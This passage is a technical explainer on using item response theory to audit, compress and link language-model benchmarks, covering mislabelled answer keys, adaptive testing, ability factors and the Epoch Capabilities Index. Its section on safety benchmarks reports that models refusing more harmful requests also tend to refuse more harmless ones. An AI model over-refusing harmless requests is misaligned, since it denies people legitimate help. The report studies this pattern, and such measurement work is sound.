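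One flawed item, from the safety benchmark AIR-Bench, asks for a negative stereotype of a South Asian "bird", slang for a woman. Language models that missed the slang wrote about actual birds and scored better than those that understood the request. About 30 of the first 100 questions in GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, had some fault, and 93% of those faults were in the grading. For one question, the grading program accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, ranked third from the bottom on the original GSM8K and second from the top on the revised version. Schilling-Wilhelmi, Alampara and Jablonka (2025), in *Lifting the benchmark iceberg with item-response theory*, also found that minor implementation details can change the ranking of language models.

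The largest audit is by Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. It covers 114 language models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, four of which ask which of several responses is best. Their method uses the four-parameter model, which has a floor, c, and a ceiling, d:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

They first estimated abilities from the 16,300 items on which the language models' results broadly agreed with their overall ranking. With those abilities fixed, they fitted every item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. As ability increases, the probability of matching the answer key rises towards 1 when d = 1 and falls from c towards 0 when d = 0. For example, with d = 0, c = 0.8, a = 2 and b = 0, a language model at θ = −1 has a 70% chance of matching the key and one at θ = 1 has a 10% chance. An item is suspect if the falling curve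 has the higher likelihood.

The falling curve fitted better for 874 items, about 5% of those tested. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had a wrong answer key, excluding items with no single best answer. Ranking items by low discrimination in the ordinary two-parameter model worked nearly as well for the first 100, of which 95% were mislabelled, compared with 98% for the new method. Over the first 200, the share fell to 72.5%, probably because noisy or ambiguous items also have low discrimination.

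These percentages depend on who decides that a key is wrong. Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, judge each key after reading other strong models' arguments for and against it. Since their method flags items on which strong models reject the key, part of the 95% reflects agreement among strong models. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 test-takers left the ranking of items almost unchanged, but that check can't detect mistakes that strong models share.

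GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions written and checked by experts, shows how such mistakes could arise. Land and Bikel assumed all its answer keys were right, but their method still flagged 6 of its 165 items. On those items, weak language models seemed to guess while strong ones converged on the same plausible wrong option. A wrong key produces the same pattern in the response matrix. This limits how far anyone can automate an audit of tests for dangerous capabilities, because their items are often just as hard for a non-specialist to check.

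An audit needs fewer language models than a precise estimate of each item's discrimination. With 57 models instead of 114, 97% of the top 100 items were still mislabelled, compared with 90% with 29 models and 71% with seven. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

Land and Bikel trace most of the errors to mechanical labelling rules, mistakes copied from older datasets and questions with no single best answer. Developers train reward models to score other models' answers. One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the answer key on 78% of the flagged questions, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have seen the benchmark's labels in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to benchmarks of this kind.

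Wrong answer keys distort ability estimates most near the top of a scale. Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's items have wrong keys and a language model solves 99% of the others, for a score of 94%. If the items are equally difficult and follow the Rasch model, that score puts its ability 2.8 logits above their difficulty, compared with 4.6 logits if only the correctly keyed items are counted. The two-parameter model partly reduces this error, because an item with a wrong key tends to get a discrimination near zero and then hardly counts towards θ. It doesn't correct for a grader that rejects one language model's way of writing numbers, because that lowers the language model's results on many items that work well for all the others.

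### Saturation at the top

Zhou and colleagues used item parameters to ask whether benchmarks can still tell the best language models apart. They tested 12 models, eight strong and four deliberately weak, on 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks.

The estimator consists of two small neural networks. One takes a language model's identity and outputs its ability, θ. The other takes an item's identity and outputs its discrimination, difficulty, floor and ceiling. The four-parameter formula converts these five numbers into a chance of success, and the two networks are trained together to reduce the same loss that joint maximum likelihood minimises. The item network does not use the text of the question, so adding a new item requires retraining.

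The networks correctly predicted 80% of the answers held out of the training data, compared with 72% for the best conventional fit. Zhou and colleagues also estimated abilities separately on two halves of the held-out data. The rank correlation between the halves was 1.00 for their method and 0.97 for most of the others. This advantage is very small, because with 12 models a correlation of 0.97 means that only one pair changed places.

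Each item's parameters rest on only 12 right-or-wrong answers. Those answers can form at most 4,096 patterns, so most of the 41,871 items must share their pattern with at least one other item. Any difference between the estimates for two such items comes from the fitting procedure. When the researchers refitted the networks on random subsets of the items, the new parameters correlated at 0.74 to 0.95 with the original ones, but every refit used the same 12 language models. A different 12 might have given quite different values, and the simulations by Jiang and colleagues give reason to worry about this.

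Averages over whole benchmarks are more believable, and they suggest saturation. The hardest items rarely had a difficulty above 1.0, while the ability of DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest models tested, was well above 3.0. With a discrimination of 1 and no guessing, a language model two logits above an item solves it 88% of the time, and most items were even easier for DeepSeek-V3. Zhou and colleagues measured the room left for progress by the slope of each item's curve at the highest ability in the group. GPQA Diamond and TheoremQA, a set of university-level theorem questions, had the most room, while GSM8K and ARC-C, a set of school science questions, had the least. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so these items must separate today's leading systems even less well.

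Zhou and colleagues also found low ceilings on many items in GPQA Diamond and TheoremQA, which they attribute to vague or badly designed questions. Land and Bikel point out that a low ceiling can also occur because the answer key is wrong or the item is too hard for every model in the group. The last explanation is hard to rule out with 12 models.

Zhou and colleagues compared benchmark rankings of strong models with a reference that combined two public leaderboards on which people vote for the answer they prefer. Rankings from all 41,871 items had a rank correlation of only 0.24 with this reference, and a random 1,000 items did no better. The 1,000 items with the most information reached 0.90. Given the values this statistic can take, these results imply that the comparison involved just seven models, or 21 pairs. The full set ordered eight pairs differently from the voters, and the selected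 set only one. Seven models are too few to settle much, but the many easy items do seem to have obscured the differences that the useful ones showed.

Choosing the 1,000 items with the highest discrimination worked much worse, with a correlation of 0.38. Those items separated the weak models from the strong ones, but the strong models all got nearly identical scores, probably because the items were too easy for them.

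### Recovering a full score from a few items

If many items are redundant, a short test should predict the score on the full benchmark. The first well-known demonstration for large language models came from Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*. They used results from 395 language models and estimated scores on MMLU, which has about 14,000 items, from just 100 of them. The average error was about 2 percentage points. Their method works as follows:

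1. Fit an item response model with several abilities to three quarters of the language models, so that each item has a short list of parameters.
2. Group the items into 100 clusters with similar parameters, and keep the item nearest the centre of each cluster.
3. Give those 100 items to a new language model, and average its results with each item weighted by the size of its cluster.
4. Estimate the new model's abilities from the same answers, and use them to predict its results on all the items it didn't take.
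5. Combine the average from step 3 with the prediction from step 4.

The weight on the average in step 5 is λ = B²/(V + B²), where V is the sampling variance of the average and B is the typical bias of the prediction. If the average has a standard error of 4 points and the prediction is typically off by 2 points, λ is 4/(16 + 4), or 0.2, and the prediction gets the other 0.8. As the number of items grows, V shrinks and more of the weight goes to the observed answers. B does not shrink, because it comes from the item response model's imperfect fit to the data.

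The method also worked on the newest models in the data and lost little accuracy on 40 models specialised in fields such as biology or finance. Maia Polo and colleagues expect larger errors for models that fail simple questions but solve complicated ones, or that are much more capable than the calibration group. They recommend periodically updating the selected items and their parameters.

Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024) used much more data in *metabench*, covering more than 5,000 language models and 28,632 items from six benchmarks. They doubted that 395 models could support an item response model with up to 15 abilities, and fitted one ability per benchmark. After removing items that were too easy or unrelated to the total score, they cut each benchmark to 350 items by random search. They then divided the ability range into bands and kept the most informative item in each, which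 left 858 items, 3% of the original set. A regression on the short-test scores and estimated abilities recovered the six benchmark scores with an average error of 1.24 percentage points, and their overall mean with an error of 0.58 points.

Random selection also performed well. Kipnis and colleagues drew 10,000 random sets of the same size, and the best of them recovered the overall mean with an error of 0.80. For GSM8K alone, the best random set was slightly better than the chosen one. Much of *metabench*'s success therefore comes from the redundancy of the benchmarks, and a smaller part from the choice of items. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) goes further, comparing random subsets and the *tinyBenchmarks* estimator with a general-purpose method of choosing predictors, which mostly selects questions of medium difficulty.

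A short test is also easier to memorise. When Kipnis and colleagues trained three small Llama models on one version of their test, their scores on that version rose by 6 to 8 points. The models' scores on a second version, made of different items, rose by between roughly zero and 3 points.

In August 2026, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied the same idea to the eight safety benchmarks described earlier. They built three fixed tests of 25 items, one for each of three broad traits they found in the data: how strictly a language model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. In each of 20 random splits, they chose the items using 75% of the language models and tested those items on the rest. For comparison, they drew 100 random sets of the same size and benchmark mix. An error of 0.01 in the table is one percentage point of the full score.

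| Fixed 25-item test | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen items | Rank correlation, random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The chosen items reduced the error by 24% for refusal strictness, 15% for truthfulness and 3% for contextual harm. The 3% reduction is too small to matter in practice. The clearest gain is in ranking language models by truthfulness.

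### Adaptive testing

A fixed test gives every language model the same items, so some will be too easy or too hard for any particular one. Adaptive testing chooses the next item in the light of the answers so far:

1. Start with an ability estimate of θ = 0, the average of the calibration group.
2. Select the unused item with the most information at the current estimate.
3. Give that item to the language model and mark the answer.
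4. Estimate θ again from all the answers so far.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of items or when the standard error is small enough.

Suppose that every item has a = 2 and that items of any difficulty are available. The first item has difficulty b = 0. If the language model solves it, the estimate of its ability θ rises to 0.52 under a standard normal prior, and the algorithm picks an item with a difficulty of 0.52. If the model fails that item, the estimate drops to 0.17, and the next item has a difficulty of 0.17. The steps become smaller as answers accumulate. Because the algorithm keeps choosing items that the model has about an even chance of solving, a weak model and a strong one may both finish near 50% correct. Models therefore have to be compared by θ rather than by percent correct.

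Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten adaptively chosen items were enough to estimate scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, which tests for needless refusals. This cost 97% to 99% less than running the full benchmark. Ten random items would save just as much, but the adaptive items gave an error 18% to 34% lower. If the error of a random subset falls with the square root of its size, ten adaptive items are about as accurate as 15 to 23 random ones.

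The advantage of adaptive testing over random item selection shrinks quickly as tests get longer. At 25 items its error was 4% to 21% lower, but by 50 items random subsets recovered scores as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. The advantage lasted longer for a combined score across the whole suite, where random subsets needed about 55 items to match 25 adaptive ones.

The reason is probably the same as for the changing weight in *tinyBenchmarks*. A random subset is a fair sample of everything in the benchmark, including quirks unrelated to θ, so its score gets steadily closer to the full score as it grows. An adaptive test concentrates on items that are informative about θ, and once θ is fairly well known, more of these items add little information about the quirks. The algorithm also tends to select items with overestimated discriminations, the problem that the split-half test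 exposed. In addition, the comparison uses the full benchmark score as its target, which suits random sampling. Adaptive items could still be the better choice for estimating θ itself at 50 items and beyond, but a random subset of 50 to 100 items is simpler and about as good for estimating the ordinary score on a single benchmark.

### Cheap scores and useful scores

All of these studies judge a short test mainly by how well it reproduces the results of a longer one. This doesn't show whether the longer test measures anything useful. If scores on a short test correlate at 0.95 with the full score, and the full score has no correlation with real-world harm, then the short test's correlation with harm must be between −0.31 and 0.31, and the 0.95 correlation gives no reason to expect it to be positive.

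The short test also reproduces the faults of the full one. If a grader unfairly marks "$7.00" wrong, the best prediction of the official score reflects that error. If a benchmark rewards language models for misunderstanding slang, its short version will to some extent reward them for it too.

Results from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues illustrate how little it proves when a short test recovers the ranking from a full one. A plain average of their eight benchmarks combines tests that reward refusal with one that penalises it, and the average correlation between the benchmarks is only 0.10. Even so, 25 adaptive items recovered the ranking of language models on this average with a correlation of 0.79. The researchers say that a reduced test doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment, or that the same items will stay informative for future models.

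Compressing a benchmark makes a model's score easier to measure, but it doesn't strengthen the case for conditioning estimates of harm on that score. A response matrix doesn't contain data on how often attacks succeed with the help of language models at different scores, so an analyst who wants to link a ten-item hacking score to the probability that an attack succeeds still needs that data from elsewhere.

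## Do language models have one ability or several?

Most fits so far estimate one ability per benchmark for each language model. A risk analyst who wants a single number for everything a model can do has to assume that its skills improve together, and that assumption fails when a developer improves one skill and leaves the others unchanged.

### Testing for a single dimension

The usual tests start from a table of correlations across language models, either between benchmark scores or between answers to single items. Factor analysis tries to reproduce that table with a few unobserved factors. In the terms of *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), it separates the variance that tasks share from the variance specific to each one. If there is only one factor, each benchmark has a loading, λ, which is its correlation with that factor. The predicted correlation between benchmarks j and k is then

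r = λⱼ × λₖ

If four benchmarks have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on a single factor, the last two should correlate at 0.42, the product of their loadings. A correlation of 0.70 would leave a residual of 0.28, which would suggest that the two benchmarks share something besides that factor.

Fit indices summarise the residuals. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit, and by convention a value below 0.06 counts as close fit. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the fitted model with one in which nothing correlates, and should exceed 0.95. Horn's parallel analysis splits the correlations into components, ordered by how much variance each explains, and does the same with random data of the same size. An analyst keeps only the components that explain more variance than their random counterparts.

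The share of variance that the first component explains cannot show by itself whether models have one ability or several. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that on four benchmarks this share fell from 92% among eight models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. Purely random scores for four models on four benchmarks would give a share of about 60% on average, so the fall does not establish that models are becoming more specialised. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

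### Several abilities in one formula

In multidimensional item response theory, an item draws on a weighted sum of abilities. With two abilities, the formula is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)))

Each ability has its own discrimination, a₁ or a₂, and d sets how easy the item is. If an item has a₁ = 1.2, a₂ = 0.6 and d = −1.2, a language model with abilities of 1 and 0 has a 50% chance of solving it, and so does one with abilities of 0 and 2. Psychometricians call this formula compensatory because strength in one ability makes up for weakness in the other.

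The answers alone can't determine what the abilities are. Suppose each language model is plotted as a point, with θ₁ on the horizontal axis and θ₂ on the vertical axis. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes every model's coordinates and every item's weights, but not the weighted sums. In the example, the item's weights become 1.27 and −0.42 and the first model's abilities become 0.71 and −0.71, which still gives a sum of 1.2. Axes for coding and mathematics can therefore fit the answers exactly as well as axes for general ability and the difference between mathematics and coding.

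Analysts must choose an orientation for the axes, for instance by fixing some weights at zero or finding axes that each match one group of benchmarks. They then name each axis after the benchmarks that load on it. These names are interpretations, although the data can provide some evidence about how many abilities there are.

### Evidence for a common factor

Language models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 among 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the results of 156 language models on ten benchmarks. It used parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep, and kept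 one, which explained 75% of the variance.

Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI warns that sparse data from a long period will show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Mixing small and large models also raises correlations. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 4,395 language models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning problems. The average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after the effect of parameter count was removed.

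The dominant factor seems to reflect more than model size, although Kearns regards it as a proxy for size. Controlling for parameter count reduced the variance of the first component only from 11.7 to 9.3, but parameter count ignores the amount of training data and so understates the effect of scale. Parallel analysis of the original scores kept five factors, compared with one in the study by Haznitrama and colleagues.

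The number of factors also depends on what the benchmarks contain. Haznitrama and colleagues then adapted three tests from neuropsychology. On a spatial memory task, GPT-5 scored 0.63 when given only images and 0.99 when given images with text. A set of benchmarks without images would not reveal this gap.

A common factor shows that skills improve together, but not why. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability drives performance on unrelated tasks. In the "contingent" one, developers work on many separate skills at once because their customers want all of them. Both produce nearly the same correlations, but they have different implications for risk. If the contingent explanation is right, someone who trains a model for a single purpose can raise one skill without raising the rest, and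 past correlations will be a poor way to predict that model's abilities.

### What one factor leaves out

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures of ability using more than 4,000 language models and six benchmarks. One of them, the bifactor model, gives every item a weight on a general ability and another on an ability specific to its benchmark, and assumes that these abilities are uncorrelated. The table shows four of the six. The last column gives the probability that, among answers left out of the fit, an item a language model solved had a higher predicted score than one it failed.

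| Structure | RMSEA | Held-out prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated benchmark abilities | 0.09 | 95% |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 90% |
| General ability plus six specific ones (bifactor) | 0.05 | 95% |
| The same, with the specific abilities free to correlate | 0.04 | 77% |

A model with one general ability does fairly well, but the bifactor model does better on both measures. The most flexible structure, in the last row, has the best RMSEA but by far the worst predictions, so the choice of structure shouldn't rest on a fit index alone. Hardy and colleagues conclude that the general factor is real but that a single dimension is untenable. They also shuffled the items between benchmarks and found that flexible structures still fitted well, so the benchmarks' names are only a rough guide to what the items share beyond the general factor.

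Epoch AI looked for more than one dimension in the data behind its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability scale fitted to models' scores on many benchmarks. The first component explained about half the variance, and all its weights were positive. The second was only borderline significant in a parallel analysis. Models that scored high on it did relatively well on agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively poorly on two vision benchmarks and the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

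A borderline component is weak evidence, but later results support the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) reported that Claude models had consistently done better in software engineering than expected from their general scores, and worse in mathematics. The mathematics gap had shrunk to within one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which suggests that the gap depends on what the developer works on.

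The case against a single ability score is clearest for safety benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed the 134 language models with complete scores and found that one factor explained 47% of the variance in ability across their eight benchmarks, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Two factors explained 69%, with a CFI of 0.88, and three explained 77%, with a CFI of 0.97. The three factors are refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, the same traits that the short tests described earlier measure.

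Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, have a correlation of 0.89. Both correlate negatively, between −0.67 and −0.77, with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests. A language model that refuses more harmful requests therefore tends to refuse more harmless ones too. Truthfulness is almost unrelated to this strictness, with a correlation of 0.01.

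The evidence against a single factor is stronger than the evidence for exactly three. RMSEA never reached close fit, and another version of parallel analysis retained two factors, as did the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) in a fit to the individual items. The contextual harm factor may partly reflect how the answers were scored, because it rests on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by string matching.

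Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, argue that even planning involves two abilities. They tested eleven language models of up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 items from eight planning tasks, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Their preferred formula is noncompensatory, which means that it multiplies two chances of success:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ₁ − b₁))) × 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ₂ − b₂)))

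A language model with a 90% chance on one part of an item and a 20% chance on the other has an 18% chance of getting both right, and improving the first ability can't raise that above 20%. In the fitted model, the first ability covers judging whether an action is possible and what it would change, and the second covers judging which states are reachable and which steps every successful plan must include. The first ability grew with model size and longer reasoning, but the second barely changed.

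The statistical evidence for the noncompensatory model is weaker than it first appears. Huang and colleagues take the failure of a compensatory model with two abilities as a sign that one ability can't make up for the other. But their compensatory model gives both abilities a weight of 1 on every item, so only the sum matters, and the model is equivalent to the one-ability model with redundant parameters. They also cite BIC, but their values imply a sample size of nine, and the one-ability model would have the better BIC with a sample of ten or more. The noncompensatory model did predict held-out answers modestly better, with an accuracy of 86.1% against 84.7%, but the lack of progress on reachability tasks is a more interesting result.

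An extra dimension need not be a skill at all. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, used a latent space item response model, which adds a map to the Rasch model. Each language model and each item has a position on the map, and the chance of success falls with the distance between them:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b − distance

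As with other multidimensional models, rotating the map changes nothing, so only relative positions have meaning. The researchers fitted the map to 1,348 language models and 5,761 BBH items, and found that items from the same task often clustered by their correct answer. On one task, a language model solved all 122 items whose answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 whose answer was "No", as a model that always answered "Yes" would. Another model showed exactly the opposite pattern, and both scored close to 50%.

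Two other models in the study, a Phi and a DeepSeek variant, differed by only 14 correct answers in total, but on 2,158 items (37%) exactly one of them was right. That much disagreement could arise by chance, since two equally able models with that accuracy could disagree on up to 49% of items. The stronger evidence is that their results depended on which answer was correct. When Luo and colleagues removed the estimated effect of the correct answer from the scores, Phi dropped from 396th place to 814th and DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th.

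Answer format doesn't account for everything on the map. In a separate analysis of 100 language models, adding the map improved predictions even when each model already had its own effect for every combination of task and correct answer.

Benchmark-level data are often too sparse to identify a set of abilities without added assumptions. A Bayesian version of the ECI from 2026 has four axes: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. Its test-takers include groups of people, and only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score. Repeated fits produced different axes until the analysts required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every skill and assumed that newer models in a family tend to improve. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently on the agentic axis.

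The four-axis version still predicted left-out scores much better than a single index did. Unlike any single index, it can also represent the fact that most people do well on abstract puzzles and badly on graduate-level science questions, while many language models do the reverse.

### What a general score can hide

Suppose a general score is the average of ten skills, and one of them is writing exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to break into a system. Two language models have the same average, but the second is 1.5 logits better at writing exploits and 0.17 logits worse at everything else. If the first model solves an exploit task half the time, the second solves it 82% of the time. A harm estimate based only on the average would give both models the same probability of a successful attack.

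Differences in training can produce gaps like this. Hardy and colleagues compared models while holding size and other recorded features constant. Those with a chat template, a sign of training to follow instructions, scored 1.82 units higher on the factor specific to instruction following and 0.22 lower on the general factor. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its domain. A low general score would make a model built for hacking seem safer than it is. The harm estimate can also be too high, because progress in mathematics can raise the general score even if the model gets no better at attacks.

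### Domain scales and their cost

The obvious remedy is a separate scale for the skill that the harm depends on. *Domain-specific ECI* describes how Epoch AI builds such scales. For mathematics or software engineering, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates the models' capabilities from the benchmarks in that domain. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so for that domain Epoch AI first adds some and refits the index.

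Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) presented a cyber index based on about fifteen benchmarks. One of the models it covered was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected organisations to help them secure their software. On the index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

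Newer and harder benchmarks revealed a gap in hacking ability between the two models, which some observers had thought were about equally good. According to Epoch AI, the models had seemed equal because some of the published results came from an earlier and weaker version of Mythos Preview, and because both models scored close to the maximum on several benchmarks. A domain scale therefore needs hard items as much as relevant ones.

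Even this scale combines different skills. Most of its benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a flaw, and when the index appeared there was no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. The evidence on how well models find them was mixed. Organisations using Mythos Preview reported many more vulnerabilities than before, but they had also spent much more on looking. In curl, a heavily audited code library, the model found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The index is therefore less informative about attacks through unknown flaws than about attacks through known ones.

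The domain scales also can't show whether a skill is growing faster than general capability, because Epoch AI rescales them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. They can show a sudden jump by one model, which is how the index was used for Mythos Preview.

The main drawback of scoring each domain separately is lower precision. If a tenth of a test's items concern hacking and all items are equally informative, an ability estimated from those items alone has a standard error about three times as large as one estimated from the whole test. Epoch AI requires only two benchmarks for a domain score, compared with four for a general one. It calculates uncertainty intervals partly by resampling each model's benchmarks with replacement. With two benchmarks, about half of the resamples contain only one of them, counted twice, so the interval's width depends heavily on how far apart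 the two results are. If they happen to agree, the interval can be narrow even though two benchmarks cover very little of the domain.

A multidimensional model can recover some precision by also using the general score. Suppose exploit skill and general ability both have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.9, and we know a language model's general ability almost exactly. General ability alone then predicts exploit skill with a standard error of 0.44. Ten well-matched exploit items with a = 1 give 0.63, and combining the two gives 0.36.

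But the correlation of 0.9 comes from earlier models, and it pulls the estimate for an unusual model towards their pattern. If the ten items alone put exploit skill 2 logits above what general ability predicts, the combined estimate is only about 0.6 logits above. With 100 such items, it would be about 1.7 logits above.

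## How can results from different benchmarks and years share one scale?

Epoch AI's domain scales use the unit of its general index, which covers language models from early 2023 to the present. No single benchmark is informative over that whole period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, although GPT-2 is much better. The later models o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. A benchmark can separate language models only while their scores are in the middle of its range, and Epoch AI notes that models pass through the middle quickly.

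Comparing models from different years requires linking, which puts results from different tests on one scale using items or test-takers that the tests share.

### Shared items and shared test-takers

Exams for people often repeat some items from the year before. Suppose an analyst calibrates two years' exams separately, setting the mean ability of each year's candidates to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. The difficulties of the repeated items have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.0 in the first calibration, but −0.1 and 0.8 in the second. The items haven't changed, so the difference must come from the candidates. To convert the second scale to the first, the analyst multiplies by 1.0/0.8 = 1.25 and adds 0.5 − 1.25 × (−0.1) = 0.625. An average candidate in the second year, with an ability of 0 on that year's scale, therefore has an ability of 0.625 on the first year's scale.

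Benchmarks rarely share items, but many language models are tested on several benchmarks, and their scores can place those benchmarks on one scale. Suppose one model scores 88% on an easy benchmark and 12% on a hard one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1. The model's ability is about 2 logits above the difficulty of the first and 2 logits below that of the second, so the hard benchmark is about 4 logits more difficult. A model that scored 50% on the hard benchmark is therefore about 4 logits more able than one that scored 50% on the easy benchmark, even if the two models have no test in common.

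This kind of linking suits language models better than people, who learn and forget between exams. A stored language model stays the same, so an analyst can give a 2023 model a benchmark from 2026. But a score of 0% gives very little information about the benchmark's difficulty. Old and new models usually have to be linked through a chain of intermediate benchmarks and models, and errors build up along the chain. If each of four links has an independent standard error of 0.3 logits, the whole chain has a standard error of 0.6 logits. A link that depends on one unusually specialised model can also misplace every model and benchmark further along the chain.

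### The first version of the Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues built the first version of the ECI from existing results, without running new tests for the purpose. They used the two-parameter formula with a whole benchmark in place of an item:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the language model's capability, which corresponds to θ. D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope.

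The data consisted of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which use a consistent setup. Others came from outside sources, which generally did not test every model in the same way. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to connect one benchmark with another.

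They estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by least squares, minimising the squared gaps between actual and predicted scores plus a mild penalty on large parameter values. The scale's zero point and unit were still arbitrary, so they fixed WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. On this scale, GPT-4's capability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65. The best available models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval: 0.45 to 0.67).

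Ho and colleagues also replaced the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The line fitted about as well, explaining 86.8% of the variance compared with 86.4% for the S-curve, and cross-validation didn't favor either one. Under the S-curve, a rise from 85% to 95% is a larger gain in capability than a rise from 50% to 60%, but under the straight line the two gains are equal. The benchmark scores therefore support the order of the models much better than the distances between them. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, and likens the ECI to IQ in this respect. The straight-line test is good evidence for that view.

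### The present version

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian version that keeps the same formula but replaces least squares. It treats each score as a draw from a beta distribution, a distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. The mean, μ, is the expected score from the formula, and the standard deviation is

SD = 2σ × √(μ(1 − μ))

Each benchmark has its own σ, the standard deviation of its scores when the expected score is 50%. If σ is 0.10, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50% but only 4.4 points at 95%. A benchmark with erratic results gets a larger σ and has less influence on the index. Because a beta distribution can't produce exact zeros or ones, the fit first moves all scores into the range from 0.001 to 0.999.

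The priors on capability and difficulty are flat from −50 to 50 on the raw scale, so they have little effect. Slopes and noise levels have log-normal priors. The fit estimates the spread of these priors from all the benchmarks together, which pulls extreme values towards typical ones. The difficulties must add up to zero, which fixes the scale's zero point, and the slopes must have a geometric mean of 1, which fixes the size of its unit. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so nothing in it forces capability to rise over time.

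The index includes a language model only if at least four of its normalised scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9, but it then uses all of that model's scores. The rule can exclude a very strong model until enough hard benchmarks exist.

Markov chain Monte Carlo then draws thousands of plausible sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes. Epoch AI rescales each draw so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, gets 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, gets 150:

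ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

A model's published ECI is the average of its rescaled draws, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those draws. The two anchor models have no interval because they have the same value in every draw. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to the anchors.

Intervals therefore tend to widen with distance from the anchors. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, GPT-5.1 has an ECI of 149.6 (148.6 to 150.8), while Claude Fable 5 has 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8) and the much older LLaMA-7B has 96.0 (85.6 to 103.4). That analysis used bootstrap samples instead of posterior draws, but it fixed the same two anchors. Part of the uncertainty far from the anchors is about the size of the scale's unit, and a change in the unit moves all the distant models together. Two leading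 models can therefore have overlapping intervals even when their order is fairly certain. To judge their order, an analyst needs the distribution of the difference between their scores.

The intervals also assume that a model's deviations on different benchmarks are independent. If a model is unusually good at coding and most of its scores come from coding benchmarks, those scores will deviate in the same direction and the interval will be too narrow.

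### What an ECI point is worth

The same gain in capability can raise scores by very different amounts on two benchmarks with the same difficulty. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
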